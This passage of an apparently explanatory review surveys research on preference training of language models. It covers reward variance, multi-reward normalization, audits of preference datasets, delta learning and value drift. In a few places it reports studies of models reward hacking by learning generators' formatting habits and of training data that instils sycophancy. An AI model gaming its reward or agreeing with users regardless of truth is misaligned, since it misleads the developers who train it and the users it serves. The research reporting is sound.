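where V is the average reward of the model's answers to that prompt. If all the answers score close to V, every term is small. It makes no difference whether V itself is excellent or terrible.

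Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turn this into a bound:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · s^(2/3).

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers, L is the answer length in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Reducing s by a factor of 10 lowers the limit by a factor of 4.6. The same limit holds at the start of each iteration of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF.

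A preference that is easy to separate in the data can have little effect on reinforcement learning if the model hardly ever writes the preferred kind of answer. For example, a model might give a blunt answer 99.9% of the time and a hedged one 0.1% of the time, while the reward model scores the hedged answer one point higher. With only these two possible answers, the gradient on the difference between their logits is p(1 − p) times the reward difference, where p is the probability of the hedged answer. That comes to about 0.001. If the model hedged half the time, the gradient would be 0.25, about 250 times as large. DPO's gradient on the same pair starts at β/2 however rarely the model hedges, because the dataset supplies the hedged answer.

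Razin and colleagues tested how common the problem is on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the reward was low and barely varied on many prompts. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the initial spread of rewards on a prompt correlated at 0.48 and 0.46 with how much reinforcement learning changed the prompt's average reward. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

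A second set of experiments ruled out poor exploration, where the model never happens to sample a good answer, as the sole explanation for those correlations. The researchers used classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. On low-spread inputs, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while SFT reached one quickly. The Adam optimizer didn't help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a low-spread prompt still contributes the same tiny share.

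In a simplified linear model, they prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², compared with log(1/s) for SFT. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies 1/s² by 100 but only doubles log(1/s).

A short SFT phase was the most effective remedy tested. On NarrativeQA, it raised the final reward from 0.10 to 0.54, and SFT on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, kept 96% of the full phase's benefit. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help. SFT therefore strongly influences which preferences RLHF can later strengthen, because it determines what kinds of answer the model produces at all.

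The 2023 experiments did not use rewards learned from human preferences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, supply that part. They prove that the time the average reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A hundredfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long. Like Im and Li's theorem 4.1, this result only limits speed.

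Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which depends only on how they rank answers, while variance depends on the gaps between the scores. To separate the two, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made a second version with the same rankings but smaller gaps between answers, and also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B.

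The compressed version of the true reward was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one ordinary reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

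Those correlations were computed from only a few reward models, one of them built to be extreme. The advantage of high variance also faded with longer training on an imperfect reward, as the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every language model, but not the largest gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Different reward models worked best for different language models.

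The two stages compound the disadvantage of a subtle preference. If the reward model ranks two answers correctly but gives them similar rewards, reinforcement learning has only a weak signal to learn from. Unlimited training doesn't fully make up for this, because the best RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the reward gap. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

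### Several preferences in one reward

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation helps when all the rewards for a prompt are close together, because small differences then count as much as large ones do for other prompts. It cannot fix an imbalance between two preferences combined in the same reward.

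Suppose the reward is the sum of two independent parts, fullness and candour, with standard deviations across the group of 1.0 and 0.1. Candour then supplies about 1% of the total variance of 1.01. An answer one standard deviation fuller than average gains 0.995 in advantage, while one that is one standard deviation more candid gains 0.0995. The push towards candour is therefore a tenth as strong, and the variation in fullness usually outweighs it. For each part, the table shows how often the better of two answers on that part gets the higher advantage, assuming both parts are normally distributed.

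| Part | Share of variance | Better answer wins, parts summed first | Better answer wins, parts normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullness | 99% | 97% | 75% |
| Candour | 1% | 53% | 75% |

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the approach in the last column, which normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sum across the batch. On a task that rewarded both correct tool calls and correct formatting, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. The gains on a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. *LightningRL* (2026) uses the same idea to train models that generate text in blocks, and reports slower convergence and lower peak performance without it.

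However, a model can learn two rewards of equal scale at different speeds. In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier. Under both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit, and the change became clear only at 0.25.

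What worked better was to pay the length reward only when the answer was also correct. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

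Only the last version was more accurate than the untrained model. The model learned the easy preference first for much the same reason as in DPO, and normalization alone did not change that.

*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that summing rewards before normalizing them makes many different trade-offs produce identical updates. But normalizing each reward before summing can also lose a trade-off. Liu and colleagues describe three answers, two of which satisfy only the first requirement and one only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They expect their method, GDPO, to preserve the difference, but the normalized rewards are (0.7, 0.7, −1.4) and (−0.7, −0.7, 1.4), which also cancel when weighted equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can interfere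 with each other.

If the model's answers are all equally candid, the small variation in the candour score is mostly noise from the judge, and normalization scales that noise up tenfold. Normalization also needs a separate score for each preference, which a standard reward model does not provide.

A developer might instead try to weaken the dominant feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by subtracting a length penalty from the score of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the audit above, and training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170 on average, as intended. But hedges take up words, so the length penalty also penalized hedging. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy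 did not change.

The runs without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, although the audit had found that this reward model scores blunt answers above hedged ones. A bias in the reward model therefore does not always reach the language model. Perhaps the language model's answers to a given prompt varied too little in confidence for reinforcement learning to act on the difference, but the experiment doesn't test that.

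### Whether repeated rounds strengthen dominant features

Developers often train in rounds, with the latest model writing the answers for the next set of pairs. If answers with one feature win most comparisons in the first round, more answers will have that feature in the second, and it could eventually crowd out other features.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tracked the features behind preferences while training a Mistral-7B model. They started with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and continued for four rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts. GPT-4o classified the features along five dimensions, including style, tone and harmlessness. The mix of features moved steadily away from that of the initial DPO model. This happened whether the new pairs were labelled by an external reward model or by the model's own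 implicit reward, so one faulty reward model cannot fully explain the shift.

When the researchers kept the mix of features steady by assigning features to each prompt through written instructions, honesty and harmlessness improved over the rounds, unlike under the other online methods. This fits the idea that the drift had harmed those qualities. But the instructions themselves may have helped, and the measure is uncertain because it relies on GPT-4o to infer why a judge preferred an answer. The experiment also used rounds of DPO, so it provides only indirect evidence about RLHF.

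Such drift may not be inevitable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on model-written data and found that traits usually stayed level or faded. When a trait did grow, the text tended to degrade too, and in the SFT runs a new random seed generally removed the effect. But preference labels can select for a trait again in every round, while SFT only copies it.

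Selection for some features weakens as they become common. Once nearly every answer opens with a greeting, the answers in a pair no longer differ in that respect, and the labels have to depend on something else. Length, however, can keep increasing until answers reach the token limit.

Retraining the reward model between rounds adds another feedback loop, because the language model's answers become the reward model's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) proves that the language model's true incentive then has two parts, the current score and the effect of its answers on the reward model's next weights. The paper attributes what it calls alignment collapse to training that ignores the second part.

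### What outsiders cannot see at the leading laboratories

The language models in these reinforcement learning experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the audited reward models at most 8 billion. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models also favour the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they could not check, because the test needs access to those models' token probabilities.

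According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops the division by the group's standard deviation to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. A prompt whose answers all score about the same then gets a small update again. In Liu and colleagues' own tool-calling test, the same change left correct formatting at 0% but barely reduced accuracy. That test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two rewards, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's results, but it shows that a detail of normalization can determine whether a model learns a preference at all.

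To estimate how weak preferences fare in a leading model, an outsider would need to know how many separate rewards its developer uses, how much each reward varies among answers to the same prompt, and how often the developer replaces the reward model. None of the studies discussed here reports those figures for such a model.

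## What chosen and rejected answers in preference datasets differ in

The leading laboratories keep most of their preference data private too, but several large datasets are open and researchers have begun to audit them. The hedging example showed that labels carry no information about a quality both answers share, so the differences between the answers matter as well as which one wins.

### What the labels reward

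Movva and colleagues look for differences without specifying them in advance. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and they subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents the result using a fixed set of 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. One language model describes each feature from five strong examples, and another checks the description on 300 further pairs. Finally, a regression on these features gives length-adjusted effects like those cited earlier for Markdown and hedging.

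They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, predicting the labels from the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The other third is still unexplained and could easily include subtle preferences.

The table gives some of the results. PRISM consists of conversations about contested values, and Community Alignment is a multilingual dataset from Meta.

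| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Advises directly instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
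| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Movva and colleagues think the Community Alignment annotators tended to reject answers that brought up sustainability because it was irrelevant to those prompts. Political opposition seems a less likely reason, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on the labels could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

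The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because many of the rejected answers were proper refusals of toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. The reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers because it fitted its labels well. Developers who mix Chatbot Arena votes with HH-RLHF also get conflicting labels on harmful requests.

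*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025), a second audit of Chatbot Arena, examined why people voted as they did. The researchers had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes and merged the 4,469 distinct reasons into categories, 21 of which covered more than 89% of them. Clarity was a suggested reason for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. When 50 people judged a sample of the votes, they chose "other reasons" only about 8% of the time.

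These are GPT-4o's guesses about why people voted as they did. The method also drops any category found in under 1% of the votes, so the list would omit a rare preference even if the people who held it felt strongly about it. Still, GPT-4o cited clarity far more often than accuracy.

### Which values the data covers

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, started with a fixed list of seven groups of human values from the philosophical literature. They labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF entries by hand and trained a classifier on those labels to label the rest. Human checkers agreed with the classifier 84% of the time on a sample of 500.

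| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical, but the design nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that HH-RLHF teaches nothing about values. The two entries in a pair usually share the whole conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may never reach the part that differs. The categories also depend largely on what the user asked. One entry counts as "justice" because the user asks how to buy a slave, and it probably would with either reply.

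The audit is better evidence about coverage. About 3,000 of HH-RLHF's 169,000 pairs concern justice or rights, as do roughly eight of the 19,578 entries (0.04%) in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. By the unequal-shares formula given earlier, a behaviour with so little data contributes almost nothing to the first update, even if all its labels are correct.

### How often another judge disputes the label

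Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, studied UltraFeedback and four other DPO datasets. They used a language model to label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both answers. Requests for information were the largest category, at 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer. In four of the five datasets, the reward model preferred the chosen answer in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a set of programming pairs, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse answer easier to spot.

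If a quarter of the labels were random errors, the margin would stop growing at log 3, or about 1.1, by the formula for flipped labels. That is an upper estimate of the damage, because some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture from the five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts and a chosen answer that the reward model also preferred. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. But it also changed the balance of tasks, so cleaner labels may not explain all of the improvement.

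### When raters disagree

A label can also look wrong because another rater wanted something else. Suppose two answers differ in one feature, that their internal representations differ by a vector d, and that the answer with the feature wins a share w of the votes. Chosen minus rejected is then +d in a share w of the pairs and −d in the rest, which averages to

w·d − (1 − w)·d = (2w − 1)·d.

The first training step depends on this average. If raters split 60–40, the average is only a fifth of d, even though the two answers differ as much as before and every rater may be certain of their choice.

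The table assumes that each rater follows their own preference 99% of the time. A model trained on only one rater's choices would learn a margin of 4.6 for or against the feature.

| Raters who want the feature | Votes it wins | Average difference | Margin after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0.98 d | 4.6 |
| 80% | 79% | 0.59 d | 1.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.20 d | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
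| 30% | 30% | −0.39 d | −0.8 |

When labels from different annotators are pooled, a preference they disagree about looks like a weak one, and the model learns the opposite of what the minority wants. More training won't help, because the pooled labels don't record which annotator chose which answer.

Raters can disagree about which features they prefer. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary by annotator in the Community Alignment dataset. Annotators differed by far the most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Answers in paragraphs were chosen much less often overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. Fitting this preference separately for each annotator slightly improved predictions of that person's later choices. HH-RLHF doesn't record which rater produced each label, so it can't be used to tell whether a feature with no average effect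 divides the raters or doesn't matter to them.

### How similar model-written answers are

Even raters who all agree cannot express their preference if the answers they are offered are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike such answers are. In its survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers were picked to lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. In every country the typical person was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations.

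The 21 language models that answered the same prompts varied less than people did. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases, and at least one stressed security in 30%. Sampling more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values, since answers can be worded differently and still express the same values.

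Zhang and colleagues then tested how this affects training. They took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer closer to one assigned value, which removes disagreement between raters. SFT, DPO and GRPO all produced models that beat the original only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" widened the value gap and raised win rates to between 70% and 90%.

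The judge made some mistakes and also graded the final models, so the win rates show only that the models learned to score well with that judge. But its errors cannot explain the difference, because it labelled every version of the data. The difference came from greater contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, which helped even with secular values, which the models already favoured.

How answers are collected determines what else a model can learn from a dataset. PRISM sampled its answers independently from many models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment prompted for diverse values, and its answers differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

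### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Choosing which models write the answers can even replace a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve through preference training on answers that are no better than its own, as long as the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

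Their simplest experiment treats the number of bold section headings as quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT reproduced the number of headings in its training data. DPO learned to add headings because the chosen answers consistently had one more than the rejected ones, and it went far beyond any answer it had seen, until nearly every word was a heading. This extrapolation is useful when the chosen answers are consistently better, but it is dangerous when the consistent difference is a formatting habit.

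Geng and colleagues built preference pairs without a judge, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as chosen and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The same model reached 63.0 when trained on the official Tülu 3 data, which was made with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o's judgments of the small models' pairs matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time.

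They repeated this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with either the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. In these two pairings, both answers were much better than anything the trained model could write, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement was making good behaviour less likely.

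A proof for logistic regression suggests why weak teachers can help a stronger student. Each teacher is a vector of weights, scaled to length one, and θ* is the correct vector. If the better teacher's vector θ_c points closer to θ* than the worse teacher's θ_r, then θ_c − θ_r has a positive component along θ*, however poor the two teachers are. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions, for most pairs of teachers, that error is almost perpendicular to the student's own mistakes and so does little harm.

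### How a generator's habits predict the label

Language models' errors are not entirely random. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts which answer is labelled as chosen.

Suppose the first model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the second in a share p_r. A classifier that sees only the bullet points picks the answer that has them, and guesses if both or neither do. If the models write independently, its accuracy is

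p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

With bullet points in 80% of one model's answers and 20% of the other's, only the chosen answer has them in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The two answers match in another 32%, where guessing is right half the time. The total is 64% + 16% = 80%. (The result holds without independence too, because the overlap cancels out.)

In Geng and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's judgment of quality matched the label about 80% of the time. A formatting habit that matches the label in 80% of pairs would therefore predict it about as well as quality does, and a model can detect formatting much more easily. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would still leave the habit matching the label in 80% of them.

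Averages over a whole dataset can hide such habits. If the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its programming answers, and the second does the reverse, bullet points don't predict which model wrote an answer in an even mixture of the two subjects. But a classifier given the subject can still identify the model correctly 80% of the time. Language models can easily distinguish mathematics from programming, so they can learn both shortcuts.

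To measure this, Curci and colleagues took answers to school mathematics problems and represented each one by 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the marks around a final answer, but not length. A classifier using these features had an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one. They picked the second pair to show how extreme the problem can become, and both results come only from school mathematics.

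They also trained several models on the same prompts with different answers. The first column of results uses the original dataset, in which a judge ranked answers from many models. The second averages results over five pairs of generators, with the larger model's answer always chosen. The third uses answers from nine generators, ranked by the generators' benchmark scores without a judge.

| Model trained | Many models, judged | Single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
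|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

These figures are changes in average benchmark score, in points, over four tests for the first model and seven for the others. Using more generators closed between 16% and 39% of the gap for three models and none of it for Mistral-7B. Much of the benefit was in following instructions, where Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.11 points, though it lost 3.11 on school mathematics.

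The partial gain makes sense given how the nine generators were used. Curci and colleagues sorted them into three tiers and always labeled the higher-tier answer as chosen. Only the middle tier's answers appear as both chosen and rejected, so any habit common in the top tier and rare in the bottom one still predicts the label. A judge who sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer makes such habits less reliable predictors.

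During training, the models ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the judged data, yet improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the models raised their implicit rewards by learning the generators' characteristic patterns. The evidence is consistent with this interpretation but indirect, because they did not remove those patterns from the data and retrain. When the two generators in a single pair differ greatly in size, their answers might also be easier to rank because they differ more in quality.

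It is unclear why Geng and colleagues' recipe worked so well and Curci and colleagues' versions did not. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models and used generators from the Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma2 families, but not the Qwen 2.5 pair that had matched Tülu 3. In three of their pairs, length was one of the habits that differed, with the chosen answer longer in more than 80% of cases, but in the two OLMo2 pairs it was longer less than half the time. The most likely explanation is that some pairs of models differ mainly in quality and others mainly in habits, and that you can't tell which from the difference in size.

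### What models learn from pairs of reasoning

When answers can be checked, the chosen and rejected ones may differ in correctness, but a model can improve at mathematics even when trained to prefer incorrect solutions over correct ones. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on every combination of correct and incorrect solutions, all written by one 4-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Choosing correct over incorrect solutions worked best.

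Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Another possibility is that some of the gain doesn't depend on which answer is labeled "chosen". Geng and colleagues' control experiment suggests otherwise, since the model got slightly worse when they swapped the labels.

A further experiment varied the quality gap by using increasingly strong models for the chosen solutions. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose steadily. An AI judge rated each solution on five qualities, including coherence (whether each step follows from the last), and the gap widened on all five. Selecting pairs with a large gap in coherence most reliably gave good results with less data. With 5,000 selected pairs, the model did about as well as with all 16,500.

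This is encouraging for subtle preferences, since coherence is harder to see than length or bullet points. But the judge did not rate formatting separately, and stronger models may also format their answers differently from weaker ones. The experiments cannot rule out that the model partly learned the generators' habits.

### Differences that nobody can see

A model can also learn from a difference too small to notice, if the difference is consistent. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on random samples of neutral-looking pairs, made with the delta learning recipe and taken from the preference data for the open model Olmo 3. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, increased with the number of pairs, much as success on the DPO objective did.

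Small samples did not produce the effect. Matching the fully trained model's sycophancy took at least 75,000 pairs, so deleting over 70% of the data would leave the behaviour intact. The paper calls sycophancy a diffuse signal, spread too thinly across the data for simple filtering to remove.

A rough calculation shows how training could pick up a difference too small to notice in individual pairs. Suppose chosen answers are on average slightly more agreeable than rejected ones, and the average difference is a hundredth of the standard deviation of the difference across pairs. Picking the more agreeable answer in each pair would then identify the chosen one 50.4% of the time, which is practically the same as guessing. But averaged over 75,000 pairs, the difference is 2.7 times its standard error. Training averages over pairs in a similar way, so unrelated differences largely cancel while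 a small, consistent one accumulates.

The paper goes further and suggests that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. Its results on sample size could instead reflect a property of the data, because a slight, consistent difference in agreeableness between the two generators would produce the same pattern.

Selecting pairs can concentrate such a signal. Training on the 25,000 sycophancy-inducing pairs that Hu and colleagues selected from 740,000 candidates produced more sycophancy than training on a random subset. Methods like Movva and colleagues', which keep only features a language model can describe, could miss such a signal, as a human reader would.

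## Whether preference training changes a model's values

If the two answers in most preference pairs express much the same values, training on those pairs should leave a model's values roughly unchanged. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts* by measuring, at regular intervals during SFT and then preference training, which side models took on contested questions.

### Measuring values as stances

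The test uses 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate action and the death penalty. The model answers every question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and averaging these probabilities gives a stance distribution for the topic. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92.

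Drift magnitude is a stance's share at the end of a training phase minus its share at the start, so a rise from 30% to 68% neutral is a drift of +0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the phase's steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low point.

These stances are a narrow sample of what people mean by values. They cover political and social opinions, but not whether a model admits doubt or refuses to flatter. The "neutral" label includes both balanced answers and refusals to answer.

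### How far each stage moved the stances

Bhatia and colleagues started with pretrained Llama-3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on one of two datasets: WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

SFT changed the stances quickly. Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of roughly 6,000, so this was about as early as they could have detected a change. Training on Alpaca barely moved the same model's neutral share but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

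The models' stances reflected their training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then did preference training on about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with three passes through the data. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model. SimPO compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to lead by a fixed margin. They concluded that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift".

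The shifts the paper reports on UltraFeedback are too large to call "minimal". SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than SFT on Alpaca did. With 50 questions per topic, a shift of a few hundredths could be noise, but these are several times larger.

The neutral share fell in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three topics, by between 0.05 and 0.24. If the starting model had learned its neutrality from WildChat's refusals, the drop may reflect a change in how often the model refuses more than a change in its political opinions, because the answers that replaced refusals would have taken a side.

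### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference pairs were the reason preference training moved stances less than SFT did, so they measured how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in stance. They call this the value gap and compute it as the Euclidean distance between the two answers' stance distributions. If the chosen answer is 80% supportive and 20% neutral, and the rejected one is 70% supportive and 30% neutral, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. The maximum is 1.41, which occurs when each answer is 100% one stance and the two stances differ.

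In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the gap was very small for most pairs on the topics tested. The answers differed more in verbosity, tone and writing style, which agrees with the dataset audits. However, a distance has no sign, so it does not show whether the differences cancel or add up across pairs. The average signed difference would show this.

To test the idea, the researchers made pairs with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one answer in favour of each topic and one against. In one version of the data, the supportive answer is always the chosen one, and the other version uses the same texts with the labels swapped.

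For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, the change in stance on immigration depended on the algorithm. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the share of supportive responses by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15, and PPO did not change it. DPO can evidently change a model's stances a great deal when the responses in each pair differ in stance.

The experiment shows that a model will learn a conspicuous value, but not that it would learn a slight difference in fairness or candour. The Qwen model was instructed to reflect its assigned view clearly in every response, and in one sample answer it counts itself among "pro-choice advocates". A stance stated that openly is probably as easy to learn as length or formatting.

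### How far DPO can reverse a stance

According to the paper, DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours but moves the model only partway towards one it disfavours. For immigration, the main text describes this partial shift as a 0.46 change in support, but in the appendix 0.46 is the rise in opposing answers, and support fell by only 0.06. Most of the new opposition came from answers that would previously have been neutral.

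A rise of 0.46 is close to one of 0.53, and immigration is only one topic. This table gives the rise in whichever stance the labels favoured, for two models already trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama-3-3B, towards support | Llama-3-3B, towards opposition | Qwen3-4B, towards support | Qwen3-4B, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Progressive economic policy | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
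| Climate action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Llama's reversal on abortion was nearly complete, because a stance whose share rises by 0.90 must end with at least 90% of the total. Most of Llama's answers on climate action also became opposed, although at least 40% of the starting model's answers had been supportive. Qwen fits the paper's description better. Its supportive share on climate action fell by 0.37, but most of that went to neutral answers and only 0.08 to opposing ones.

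Drift magnitude is also an awkward measure for this comparison, because a stance that starts at 70% can rise by at most 30 percentage points. A disfavoured stance has more room to rise, which could hide some resistance to change in the Llama results.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the resistance to DPO's reference model. They argue that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already considers the chosen answer likely. But every pair starts with the same weight of one half, whichever answer the reference model prefers. A simpler explanation is that the disfavoured stance starts with a lower probability, so the same gain still leaves it less likely than the favoured one, as with the wrongly ranked pairs described earlier.

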